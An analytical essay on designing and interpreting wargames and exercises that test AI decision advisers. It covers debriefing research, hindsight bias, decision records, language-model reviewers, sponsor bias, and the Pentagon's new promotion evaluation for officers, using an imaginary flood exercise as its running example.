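The two analyses give different impressions of who should lead a review. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's data, debriefs with a facilitator had an effect of 0.75 and those without one 0.25, but the lower figure comes from only two samples. Keiser and Arthur found that reviews of team performance worked better when the team led them, while individuals learned more when an expert led. *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training* (2026), a small randomised trial, found that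 teamwork scores rose by 1.2 points with a facilitator and 1.4 without. The participants with a facilitator still rated their debriefing as more effective, which suggests that players' satisfaction with a review is a poor guide to how much they learned from it.

Evidence on recordings is also mixed. Keiser and Arthur found that objective records such as video made reviews more effective overall, but Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost the same effect with multimedia aids (0.66) as without them (0.62). In a randomised trial with newborn resuscitation teams, *Evaluation of two strategies for debriefing simulation in the development of skills* found no advantage for a debriefing structured around video over a spoken one.

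These studies measure whether people improved, but not whether they correctly worked out why they acted as they did. A team in a flood exercise might decide that a software fault hid the levee report from the AI adviser, when nobody had entered the report. The players would then resolve to ask what data the adviser uses, and they would probably do better next time even though their explanation was wrong. A recording of the exercise could be essential for finding that mistake, even if it added little to what they learned.

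What teams learn from a review can distort experiments in which each team plays twice. If flood scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a typical review might raise the next score by about 7 points, nearly as much as the 8 points the imaginary adviser added. Designers should therefore postpone the teaching part of the review until both games are over. Holding the same review after every first game is a weaker solution, because teams that have just used the adviser will discuss it and the others won't.

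### How accounts go wrong

Knowing the outcome can distort an account even when everyone is honest. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about historical, political and clinical cases. Those who were told how a case ended judged that ending more probable than those who weren't told did. Even when he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they overestimated how much they would have foreseen. This hindsight bias would lead a player to say "we always knew Old Town was the weak spot" after the levee broke, even if nobody had mentioned Old Town before the engineer's call.

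Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced the research on hindsight bias. Wohlstetter described how people blamed Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, for missing warnings buried among irrelevant signals. An after-action review can be equally unfair to a player. The engineer's call at minute 15 seems crucial only to someone who has forgotten the other nine calls.

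Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists two failures and one success. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants. Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original was hard to replicate. Designers shouldn't assume that hindsight will distort every account by a known amount. But players can easily write down their expectations before they learn the result, and the notes are useful even if the bias turns out to be small.

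Players may also invent reasons without realising it. A player who asks herself why she chose Millfield will look for a sensible answer, such as the state of the roads, and may sincerely believe it. She may not remember the AI's recommendation influencing her. People can misreport even their own visible actions. *Culturally adapted meta-debriefing* (2025) examined 15 sessions in Chile in which a senior instructor coached others in leading debriefings. Observers recorded the instructor actively redirecting the trainees in 76% of their assessments, but the instructors' own reports mentioned it in only 27% of sessions. The instructors may have understood the question differently, so this doesn't prove that they forgot, but it suggests that self-reports are weak evidence about less visible things, such as what made a player change her mind.

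Players may withhold their account of a decision when a superior is present. In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), James Moorhouse, who designs wargames in Australia, describes a player who goes quiet because the boss is in the next seat. A transcript would show the silence but not the reason for it. If that player had doubted the AI's plan, reviewers might conclude that the whole team had accepted it. Facilitators can reduce this risk by collecting written accounts before anyone speaks and then calling on the most junior player first.

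A commander can blame an AI adviser for a failure and, after a success, take credit for using it shrewdly. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* cites research in which people tended to share responsibility with the AI for good results but blame bad results on a single party, sometimes the human and sometimes the machine. Players may also defer to the AI during the exercise, as when an Army War College player defended a faulty plan by appealing to the machine's authority. Reviewers can't correct for these biases by assuming that players always blame the AI, because players may just as easily protect it.

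### Correcting the wrong mistake

The naval game in *Biased Error Attribution* shows how hard it can be for players to find their own error, even with no superior present. The researchers analysed six test games from each of 26 people, all of whom played video games. Each player divided five aircraft between defending a carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, a defence adviser and an attack adviser each recommended how many aircraft to send, and the player had 30 seconds to decide. The screen showed a running score but did not show which earlier decisions had raised or lowered it.

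The defence adviser tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived. Players scored higher when they sent aircraft later and gradually, since each could stay active for only two minutes. The timing of the attack mattered much less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often kept the same defensive strategy and delayed their attack instead. They were much more likely to keep their attack timing after a good game (p = 0.002).

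The researchers conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser. There is reasonable support for the claim that they blamed the wrong decisions, although some players did change their defence after losing, and the "best" defence was only the one that had scored best in these games. The claim that they blamed the wrong adviser is more speculative, because a player who delays the attack may blame the attack adviser or may just want aircraft in reserve. After each game, the researchers asked players whether either adviser had made a completely incorrect suggestion and what they would do differently, but they haven't analysed the answers. They also had no group with a single adviser or with immediate feedback on each decision, so the researchers can't tell whether having two advisers, or waiting for results, caused the mistake.

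Rerunning the game with one decision changed can help reviewers find the decisive error. In the naval game, they could delay the defence in one rerun and the attack in another, then compare average scores. For the flood, the control team could rerun its model with the second evacuation order replaced. Reruns show which decision mattered only as far as the model is accurate, and they don't show why the players made it.

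### Records from the moment of decision

The best protection against a distorted account is a record that players made before they had a reason to distort it. A judgement written before the advice appears is especially valuable, and designers also need it to count switches. Each player notes a preferred plan and a confidence level, for example "Riverside and Old Town, 60% sure". If each note takes 30 seconds, 12 decisions take up six minutes of a 40-minute game. Writing the notes may also make players more committed to their first idea and more critical of the advice. Teams without the adviser should write the same notes, or the two arms will differ in more than the AI.

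A timestamped log of prompts and outputs requires no extra work from players during play. The naval experiment logged the advisers' suggestions, the players' actions, the time each decision took and the final score. Such a log shows what the adviser displayed and when, but not whether anybody read it. Players who know their commander will see the log may avoid asking basic questions. The clocks on different computers also have to match, because an error of one minute can reverse the apparent order of a phone call and a change of plan.

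Screen and voice recordings fill some of these gaps. They can show that a player had the recommendation open for 50 seconds, or that a colleague read it aloud. They don't reveal a doubt that a player kept to himself, and microphones may make people more guarded. Most of the work is in the analysis afterwards. A 40-minute session with six players produces four hours of individual recordings, which take 20 hours to analyze at a rate of five hours per hour recorded.

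Designers can record players' opinions as they change by sending short questions during play, such as "Which districts would you evacuate now, and how sure are you?" Four questions at 20 seconds each take 80 seconds. The wording must be neutral, since "Have you considered the levee?" would remind players of the levee when the exercise is testing whether they think of it on their own. Pausing the clock for questions protects the players' time but gives them extra time to think, which they wouldn't have in a real crisis. To check whether the questions changed the decisions, designers can ask them of only half the teams in each arm and compare the two halves.

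Replay-prompted recall does not disturb the game, because each player watches the recording after play and says what he or she was thinking at chosen moments. The recording gives players more to go on than memory alone, but it can also help them invent a more convincing reason for what they did. The replay should take place before the group discussion and before anyone learns the outcome. Replaying all 40 minutes with pauses could easily take over an hour, but reviewers can save time by showing only the two minutes before and after each change of plan.

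### A disputed change of plan

The timeline below shows another imaginary flood team early in its game. The team leader has to choose which districts get the 5,000 bus seats.

| Minute | Record | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Written judgement | Leader prefers Riverside and 2,000 people from Old Town, 60% sure |
| 5 | AI log | Adviser recommends Riverside and Millfield |
| 7 | Screen recording | Leader keeps the recommendation open for 50 seconds |
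| 9 | Voice recording | A colleague reports that one lane of the Old Town road is closed |
| 11 | Short question | Leader prefers Riverside and Millfield, 80% sure |
| 55 | Review | Leader says, "I'd settled on Millfield before I saw the AI" |

The leader's written judgement contradicts her account. At minute 4, a minute before the recommendation appeared, she recorded a preference for Old Town with 60% confidence, so on paper she had not settled on Millfield. If she watches the replay and says she was already leaning towards Millfield, nobody can disprove it, and 60% confidence fits that claim better than 95% would have.

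The AI log shows that the Millfield recommendation was on her screen before she changed her mind, and the screen recording makes it likely that she read it. Neither proves that it persuaded her, because she also heard about the closed lane before minute 11. The voice recording shows that she heard the road report, but not whether she acted on it. Asking her at minute 8 whether she preferred Old Town or Millfield would have made the cause much clearer. If she had already switched to Millfield, the road report could not have been the cause. If she still preferred Old Town, the advice alone had evidently not been enough.

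Comparing this leader with those of other teams can narrow the uncertainty further. Suppose many leaders start with the same preference, hear the same road report, and are randomly assigned to work with or without the AI adviser. Without it, 60% switch to Millfield, and with it 90% do. If the adviser never discourages anyone from switching, then 30 of every 90 leaders who switched with the adviser did so only because they had it. With no other information about this leader, there is a one-in-three chance that she was one of them. The comparison gives a good estimate of how often the AI changed plans, but reviewers still can't tell whether it changed hers.

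The report that follows an exercise can state as fact that the leader changed her plan after seeing the AI's advice, since the records show this. If the reviewers conclude that the advice caused the change, they should present that as an interpretation and give the road closure as an alternative explanation.

### Language models as reviewers

Some organisers now give part of this work to a language model. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, an early system in which AI, people or both could carry out any stage of a text-based wargame, including the analysis afterwards. A more recent example is the Marine Corps "Mindgame" tournament, scheduled for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Service members, government civilians and contractors play online against an AI opponent made by the company Strategy Robot, according to *Military service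 members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026). Afterwards they can question a language model that uses data from their games to identify strengths and weaknesses.

The tournament is mainly for practice. Marine Corps University describes its Fight Club, which runs such contests, as an extracurricular activity for practising tactical and operational decisions. Harper doesn't mention an AI adviser during play or a comparison group without the review tool, so the tournament is unlikely to show whether people decide better with AI advice, or even whether the tool helps them learn. Giving the tool to a random half of the players at first, then comparing the two groups' later games, would be an easy way to test whether it helps them learn.

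Such a tool is worth trying, partly because it can search all the logs and transcripts for every mention of Old Town, while a human reviewer with 20 hours per session will probably only sample the recordings. It also has no rank, so a lieutenant may be more willing to ask it whether the colonel's plan made sense, provided the colonel can't read the conversation. A computer can also teach without a human facilitator. In *Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning* (2020), a randomised trial of simulated newborn resuscitation, participants who had a computer debriefing did better on knowledge and non-technical skills than those who had none. That comparison doesn't show that a computer debriefs as well as a person. Keiser, in *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, looked at 113 after-action reviews in 91 studies and found that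 researchers had mostly treated the technology as a side issue.

Even complete game data, with every order and every aircraft's position, may contain no reasons for the decisions. A Marine who tells the tool why he moved a carrier is giving an after-the-fact account, as the flood leader did, and the tool can check it only against what he wrote or said during play.

A reviewing model may also miss the same problems as the adviser. Suppose an adviser misses one supply problem in ten. If the reviewer also misses one in ten, but independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. If the reviewer is the same model and fails on the same problems, both will miss one in ten, and the review will catch none of the problems the adviser missed. Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. For distances, seats and travel times, ordinary calculation is a better check than any language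 model.

Good writing makes these errors harder to spot. In *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026), wargaming experts compared texts written by people and by a language model for a range of wargaming tasks. The model's texts were as good as or better than the human ones wherever a comparison was possible. This supports using a model to draft documents, but it doesn't show that a model can identify why a player changed a plan, because an explanation can be well written and still wrong. Turn Zero raises the same concern about AI output in wargames and argues that a person has to put their name on the final report.

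A polished draft can also keep players from voicing a disagreement. If the flood team reads in the tool's draft that the leader chose Millfield because of the closed lane, she can adopt that respectable reason, and a colleague who remembers her reading the AI's advice aloud may decide it isn't worth arguing. The players should therefore not see the draft until each of them has given an account. The draft should also cite the minute and the record behind each claim, and list other explanations that fit the same records.

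The US Naval War College took a similar precaution in Global 21, a wargame with more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. Analysts fed game data into an AI system called MAGE during play, kept its findings separate from their own and then compared the two, according to *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, 2026). The paper warns that such tools can struggle to recognise which player decisions mattered and to separate important developments from noise.

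Before designers rely on a reviewing tool, they can test whether it names a cause for a decision when the records don't establish one. They could write 20 artificial session logs in which a player changes plan after seeing only the AI's advice, 20 in which the player does so after hearing only a phone call, and 20 in which the player receives both before changing plan. The tool should distinguish the first two sets and report that the cause is unclear in the third. If it confidently names one cause in the third set, it would be a poor choice for drafting the review.

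## What results in an exercise show about real decisions

Suppose a software company runs the flood exercise and reports that teams with its AI adviser averaged 68 points and teams without it averaged 60. A county official who reads this wants to know whether the county's own staff will decide better in the next real flood. The exercise supports that conclusion only if six premises hold:

- The score measures how well the teams decided.
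- The AI caused the 8-point difference.
- The players resemble the officials who will be on duty.
- The pressure and stakes resemble those of a real flood.
- The tool resembles the one the county will use, and officials will trust it about as much as the players did.
- People behave the same when nobody is watching.

If the official is 90% sure of each of the six premises, and the premises are independent, there is a 53% chance that all six hold (0.9⁶). But a premise is usually partly wrong rather than completely wrong. If players are more careful than real officials, for example, a 4-point benefit may look like 8 points, but the result still has some value. It helps to estimate how far off each premise is likely to be, and in which direction.

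### The score and what caused it

Ellison and Shepherd (2025), in *Might wargaming be another instance where “Anything you can do, AI can do better”?*, object to judging a wargame by whether players' decisions succeed. They see a wargame as a thought experiment in which players build a mental model of the situation, and they consider its insights valid if the decisions faithfully reflect those models. They also note that two players can make the same decision for different reasons.

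One team may evacuate Old Town because it understood the danger from the levee, and another because the AI adviser recommended it. Both get the same score, but only the first is likely to cope when the adviser lacks the data. Designers can tell the teams apart by changing one fact in a later turn, such as reporting that engineers have repaired the levee, and checking whether each team changes its plan. Apart from such cases, Ellison and Shepherd's standard suits researchers who study how officers think better than it suits a county buying software. The county should prefer orders that leave fewer people in danger, even if the people who gave them were confused about the river.

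Random assignment deals with differences between the teams, but it doesn't ensure that the organisers treat them alike. Players who get a new tool, a lesson in using it and a visit from its developers may try harder because they know somebody is testing AI. Players without it may lose interest, or work harder to beat the machine. The organisers can measure much of this by giving a third group of teams an equally new dashboard with the same maps and river gauges but no recommendations. Suppose teams average 60 points with no tool, 65 with the dashboard and 68 with the AI. Then 5 of the 8 points came from the dashboard and the attention that went with it, and only 3 from the advice. The organisers can truthfully tell every team with a screen that they are testing decision-support software.

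### Sponsors who want a result

The best-known case of a sponsor spoiling its own test is Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that the US Joint Forces Command ran in the summer of 2002. It combined computer simulation with live troops to try out new ideas about fast, networked warfare. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid interception, then attacked with cruise missiles and small boats. In the simulation, the attack sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

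The control team refloated the fleet and continued the exercise. It then restricted what Van Riper's forces could do, for example by barring them from firing on aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up his command partway through and protested when officials presented the exercise as support for the new ideas.

The organisers had a good reason to refloat the ships, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise a landing. Restarting can also help research by giving a second result from the same position. The problem was that the organisers weakened the enemy in the second run and then treated that run as a test the new ideas had passed.

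A sponsor of an AI exercise can also get a favourable result in less visible ways, by choosing scenarios the tool handles well or publishing only the successes. If a company runs ten exercises with a useless adviser, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck, there is a 22% chance that at least one will. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready* that the Pentagon doesn't require standardised reporting of what its wargames cost and find. The group wants a new central office to fix this, so it has an interest in making the current system look bad. But if the group is right, outsiders who see a published success can't tell how many other exercises went unreported.

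The best remedy is a written plan that the sponsor gives to someone independent before play. It should list the arms, the scoring method and the reasons for which the control team may restart or restrict anyone, and commit the sponsor to publishing the result either way.

### Substitutes for senior officials

Americans for Responsible Innovation also imagines a Pentagon wargame to which four-star generals and undersecretaries are invited. Other duties keep them away, and substitutes attend instead. The scene is an illustration rather than data, but the difficulty of getting senior officials to set aside a whole day is familiar to people who have tried.

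An exercise with substitutes can measure the adviser's benefit correctly even if they score differently from the officials they replace. If the adviser would raise officials' scores from 75 to 80 points and raises substitutes' scores from 55 to 60, the benefit is 5 points for both groups. The estimate can be wrong if the two groups respond differently to the advice.

In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) pooled 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the general public. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions, and that many of the gaps in their attitudes come from differences in the groups' makeup rather than from elites' expertise. This offers some reassurance about exercises that use members of the public in place of officials.

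Those experiments were about politics, however, and a person's response to AI advice may depend more on skill. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as members of the public of similar age and education. They also had different views of AI. In *What is Human in Judgment*, the share of the public who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans was 27 points higher than the share who disagreed. Among the cadets, it was 7 points lower. Kertzer's average is therefore a poor reason to assume that any convenient group of players can stand in for officials.

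The cadets are also imperfect substitutes for officers. One reason given for using them is that many future Army leaders will come from West Point, but any who become generals will by then have decades of experience and use very different software. The 236 cadets who completed the survey, out of 529 emailed, may also have been unusually interested.

Rank can also change how officials receive the advice. A deputy may question the AI directly and read its caveats, while a minister may only hear an aide say, "The system recommends Riverside." Designers who can't recruit the minister should at least have one player brief another, as the aide would. They can also run a few sessions with real senior officials alongside many with substitutes. Five senior teams are too few to establish that the AI helps senior officials as much as it helps substitutes, but they could show that senior officials never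 use the tool themselves.

### Stakes and observation

Although bad decisions in an exercise kill nobody, Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, agrees with Lin-Greenberg and colleagues that wargames come closer to real behaviour than surveys do. He describes Proud Prophet, an American wargame in 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. It shocked its participants and helped turn US policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. This is good evidence that a game can affect people deeply, but it doesn't show that the participants chose as they would have with real missiles. People can be horrified by a result they would have taken more care to avoid in reality.

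Ellison and Shepherd think opponents with incompatible goals push players to make the best decisions they can. But even a player who tries very hard to win can accept a 5% risk of war that a president would refuse.

Designers can't ethically recreate the stakes of a real emergency, but they can vary smaller ones. In the flood exercise, they could require half the teams to explain their orders afterwards to people who lost homes in an earlier flood. If the adviser raises scores by 8 points in both groups, its benefit is at least not very sensitive to stakes of that size. If it raises them by 8 points in one group and 2 in the other, the county should be wary of applying either figure to a real emergency.

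Being watched can change behaviour substantially. Srigley and colleagues (2014) electronically tracked hand-hygiene dispensers in a hospital and found that staff used them about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. Observed players may likewise check the adviser's figures more often than they would in their normal work, in which case an exercise would understate their over-reliance on the adviser.

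Officials in a real flood know that an inquiry may examine every order, so they may be as careful as the players, who were also being watched. Carelessness is a bigger risk in routine work, where nobody is watching and officials form the habits they bring to a crisis.

### Tools that change and trust that grows

A study of AI advice can be out of date by the time it is published. When *What is Human in Judgment* came out in May 2026, its data on the public were four years old. It argues that the time between the surveys of the public and the cadets is harmless, partly because recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. But it also says that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI is "undoubtedly" due to their exposure to AI tools since 2022. In the public survey, 25 of 9,000 people answered both questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

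A model's error rate in an exercise may be obsolete within months, but people's tendency to miss an omission in a confident recommendation may last for years, so designers should report the two separately. When a new model comes out, they can run it on the same scenario in an afternoon, without any players, to see which mistakes it still makes. They then need a few new teams to find out whether people treat the better model differently. The scenario has to stay secret until then, or the new model may have been trained on the answers.

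Trust in a tool also takes longer to develop than an exercise lasts. If an adviser is wrong 2% of the time, it has a 50% chance of getting 34 recommendations in a row right (0.98³⁴). An official who consults it ten times a day will often go three days without seeing a mistake, and after a month may have stopped checking its advice. One embarrassing failure can also persuade a whole office to ignore the tool. A player who makes 12 decisions in an afternoon has little time to develop either habit.

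Designers could test whether familiarity with an AI adviser makes officials more likely to accept its errors. A randomly chosen half of the teams would use the adviser in their ordinary work for three months before the exercise, and the rest would first use it on the day. If the experienced teams accept a planted error much more often, the usual one-day exercise overstates how well officials catch errors from an adviser they use regularly.

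### Slow distrust and 20-second approvals

The Israeli evidence makes it harder to infer real decisions from experiments. In *Black Box Warfare*, military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software rather than intelligence officers. Press reports about the war in Gaza seem to describe the opposite.

In April 2024, the magazine +972 published accounts of Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants, by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, just to make sure the person was a man. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

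Outside researchers disagree about how much weight the accounts deserve. Rautenbach calls them largely unverified but thinks they raise troubling questions about human control. *What is Human in Judgment* calls the early reports of approvals within seconds "likely incorrect". It cites a later press investigation by Dwoskin (2024) and says that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

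That explanation may be consistent with the officer's account. If a commander decides that a certain confidence level is enough for a strike, a subordinate may spend only 20 seconds on each name because there is little left to decide. The six accounts could also be accurate for particular units and weeks without describing the whole army.

The experiment and the press reports also measure different things. Suppose participants approve 95 of 100 strikes when officers recommend them and 85 when software does. They are more averse to the software's recommendations but still approve most of them. Those figures don't show how long the participants took to decide. A 20-second approval doesn't show that an officer trusted the software more than a colleague, because the officer might have spent 20 seconds on a colleague's recommendation too.

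Even if the two findings conflict, the conditions were different enough to explain it. Participants in the experiment could use their own judgement on a few imaginary cases. An officer in a war follows orders, handles dozens of names a day and may have worked with the system for months. AI can also increase the number of decisions each person handles. According to *What is Human in Judgment*, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, an AI targeting tool, to match the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war.

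Reviewers' distrust of software does little to prevent mistakes if the procedure gives them no way to act on it. Suppose 10 of every 100 names on a target list are wrong, and two of those 10 belong to women. If reviewers check only that each target is a man, they will catch two mistakes and miss eight, however suspicious they are. An exercise about such a system should therefore include the commander who decides what reviewers must check, as well as the reviewers.

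The army's records could resolve much of the dispute if they show when each recommendation appeared, when somebody approved or rejected it, what else that person opened, and how many approved targets later turned out to be wrong.

### Experiments or insight

Wargamers disagree about whether they should try to measure such things. In *Next-generation wargames*, Reddie and colleagues (2018) argued that online games could attract many more players and record enough data for researchers to test hypotheses. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues (2022) likewise see wargames as a research method for political scientists.

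Rautenbach applies this argument to AI advice in nuclear crises, where there is almost no real evidence. Like Goldblum and Reddie, he wants designers to simplify the game so that they can vary one thing and play it many times. He rejects the complaint that this makes games rigid, arguing that chess has strict rules and still allows great creativity.

Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, argues that games are useful for problems whose structure nobody fully understands, and that their results indicate possibilities rather than predict outcomes. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), of the US Naval War College, defend a similar view in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*. They say that people who seek quantitative rigour in a wargame misunderstand the method, and compare this to criticising a historian for not using regression analysis. They think a game's value lies in what players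 say to one another when a carrier sinks or a plan fails.

Compton and colleagues also warn that numerical results can be misleading. When a human umpire rules that a missile sank a ship, players can ask why and argue. When a computer model makes the ruling, they often accept it, even though it may rest on guesses hidden in the code. Players may then try to beat the algorithm instead of the enemy, and commanders may change real war plans to defeat a simulated opponent.

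Admiral Chester Nimitz has been quoted as evidence for simple games. He said that the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so often that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. He was a guest speaker at the college, praising wargames as education, and his remark is little evidence of whether they can measure anything.

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to experiments on AI advice. Compton and colleagues mainly object to computers deciding who wins the battles, and an experiment can use human umpires and dice in both arms. Ellison and Shepherd add that the same player may decide differently in two identical games, so consistent decisions aren't a good test of validity. Experimenters can reply that this variation is why they need many games.

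Simplification is the more serious worry. If designers shorten a two-day game to 40 minutes so that 100 teams can play it, they may remove the late-night argument in which a staff would have noticed that the AI's plan didn't provide for fuel. The experiment would then measure the adviser's effect precisely, but only on staffs that have less time to catch its mistakes than real staffs do.

A few long, open games are the best way to discover such problems, and designers should run them before deciding what to simplify. But twenty vivid stories about teams the adviser misled don't show that it was harmful overall, because it could have helped 180 other teams.

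### The Joint Warfighter Evaluation

On 22 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, an exercise that will help decide which colonels and Navy captains receive their first star. The exercise gives officers a military problem and requires them to make decisions under pressure. Until now, the military has judged these officers on their career records, according to *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (Oliverio, 2026).

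Human Events' *Pentagon to require testing for generals before promotion* (2026) describes six versions of the test, one for each service and one for the Joint Staff, ranging from online simulations to in-person wargames. The results will supplement existing promotion criteria, starting with the fiscal 2027 cycle. A May memo, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, lists operational analysis, communication and decision-making as the skills to assess.

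Sullivan (2026), in *How Do You Pick a Good General?*, says that selection in the Army depends on talent, timing and "tribes". Even an officer with an excellent record has little chance unless somebody on the board knows and likes him, or he has a powerful advocate. A test that every candidate takes could help an able officer who lacks such support.

#### One officer's score

Scoring individuals is much harder than comparing groups. Suppose officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and their scores on two different scenarios correlate at 0.5. If 100 officers play one scenario with an AI adviser and 100 play it without, officers' good and bad days largely average out. The standard error of the difference between groups is about 1.4 points, so a 5-point benefit would be clear.

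Suppose one colonel scores 75 and another 70. If abilities and errors both follow bell curves, there is only a 64% chance that the first colonel is really better at this kind of problem. To be more certain which is better, we would need these two to play more scenarios, since testing thousands of other colonels would barely change that figure.

Psychologists call the consistency of a score its reliability. If r is the correlation between scores on two scenarios, the reliability of an average over k scenarios is

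reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Scenarios per officer | Reliability if r = 0.3 | Reliability if r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Test designers often aim for a reliability of about 0.9 when a score will affect somebody's career. If each scenario takes half a day, reaching that level would take each officer four and a half days if r, the correlation between scores on different scenarios, is 0.5, and more than ten days if it is 0.3. Shorter scenarios would reduce the total, but they would leave less time for an enemy to react or a plan to fail.

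Unfair features of an exercise that cancel out between groups still affect individual scores. If a scenario favours infantry officers over logisticians by 8 points, a randomised comparison of AI and no AI is still fair, because both arms contain similar numbers of each. But a logistician who misses promotion by 3 points is treated unfairly, as is an officer who meets an unusually strong opponent or sits the test in the first week, before friends have started to pass on the scenario. Each service will need several scenarios of known difficulty, and opponents who play to the same standard for everyone.

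If officers use an AI adviser during the test, the board will also need to know whether it is scoring the officer's ability or the AI's. *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions* (Davis, 2026), a short summary of a report in The Hill, lists "AI-enabled evaluations" among the test's formats. That could mean AI that advises the officers, plays the enemy or grades the answers. All officers should have an equally good adviser and be familiar with it beforehand. An AI grader would need checking against human graders.

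#### Does a high score predict a good general?

Even a perfectly reliable score might predict little about an officer's later performance. Sullivan warns that the evaluation could measure "the wrong thing more precisely", because generals do much more than fight. A brigadier general who runs a training base or negotiates with an ally may never face anything like the test.

The Pentagon could compare officers' scores with their performance years later. But it will only see how the promoted officers perform as generals, and if the score influences promotion, most of them will have scored well. With few low scorers for comparison, a useful test could appear to predict nothing. One remedy is to run the evaluation for a few years without showing promotion boards the results, but the current plan leaves no time for that.

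#### Who designs the test

Stuart Scheller, a former Marine lieutenant colonel who advises the Pentagon on personnel, chairs the committee behind the evaluation. Vandergriff's *Revamping the Military Promotion and Personnel System* reprints a 2023 article in which Scheller called for wargames between officers of the same specialty, with winners given preference in promotion. Having campaigned for the idea, he may be the best person to build it, but someone else should decide whether it works.

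The politics of promotions make the evaluation's independence more important. In July 2026, 15 members of Congress asked the Pentagon who was designing the evaluation and what part serving generals and admirals would have in approving it. They wrote that Hegseth had removed or blocked 22 prospective one-star officers within a year without explanation (Office of Rep. Cisneros, 2026). Scott (2026) reports in *Pentagon To Launch Battlefield-Style Evaluation For General Promotions Under Hegseth* that many of the officers whose promotions Hegseth blocked were Black or female.

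Hegseth calls the evaluation an "objective equalizer". It could restrain favouritism, but only if the rules bind the people in charge. If they can decide how much the scores count after seeing them, they can cite a high score to promote one officer and ignore another officer's high score to reject him or her. The Pentagon should fix the weight of the score in advance and let outsiders check whether officers with similar abilities but different backgrounds get similar results.

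### Checking a game against the world

A county that buys the flood adviser can test some of the six premises by comparing how officials use it at work with how players used it in the exercise. Suppose players opened the data behind a recommendation 80% of the time, but the system's logs show that officials do so only 25% of the time in the following six months. In the exercise, players who opened the data caught 70% of planted errors and the others caught 10%. If opening the data caused the difference, officials at work would catch only about 25% of errors, compared with the 58% that the exercise suggested.

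Logs don't record whether an official understood what was on the screen, and often nobody learns what the right decision would have been. Small, frequent emergencies are more informative than a rare catastrophe, because the county soon finds out which roads flooded and which buses ran empty. During these events, the county can run a new version of the AI adviser without showing anyone its recommendations, then compare them with what happened. This tests the software safely but doesn't test how people would respond to it.

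A state with 40 counties could give the AI adviser to 20 of them, chosen at random, a year before the rest, and compare how the two groups handle that year's storms. Before the year starts, the exercise's designers should write down what the exercise leads them to expect, so that they can't reinterpret a disappointing result afterwards.

Live exercises test the steps between an order and its effect. In a simulated evacuation, 5,000 people leave as soon as the team sends the buses. With real vehicles, organisers may discover that half the drivers don't answer their phones, or that the adviser stops receiving gauge data when the mobile network is busy. To avoid the problem Millennium Challenge had, organisers should finish the decision game before the live part begins, so that nobody has to rescue a losing side to keep the live exercise going.

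Other researchers should also repeat the original exercise with new players, a current model and a different sponsor. If three such trials show benefits of 8, 7 and 9 points, the county can be fairly confident that the adviser helps in exercises of this kind. If they show 8, 0 and 1, much of the first result probably came from luck or from how its sponsor ran the sessions.
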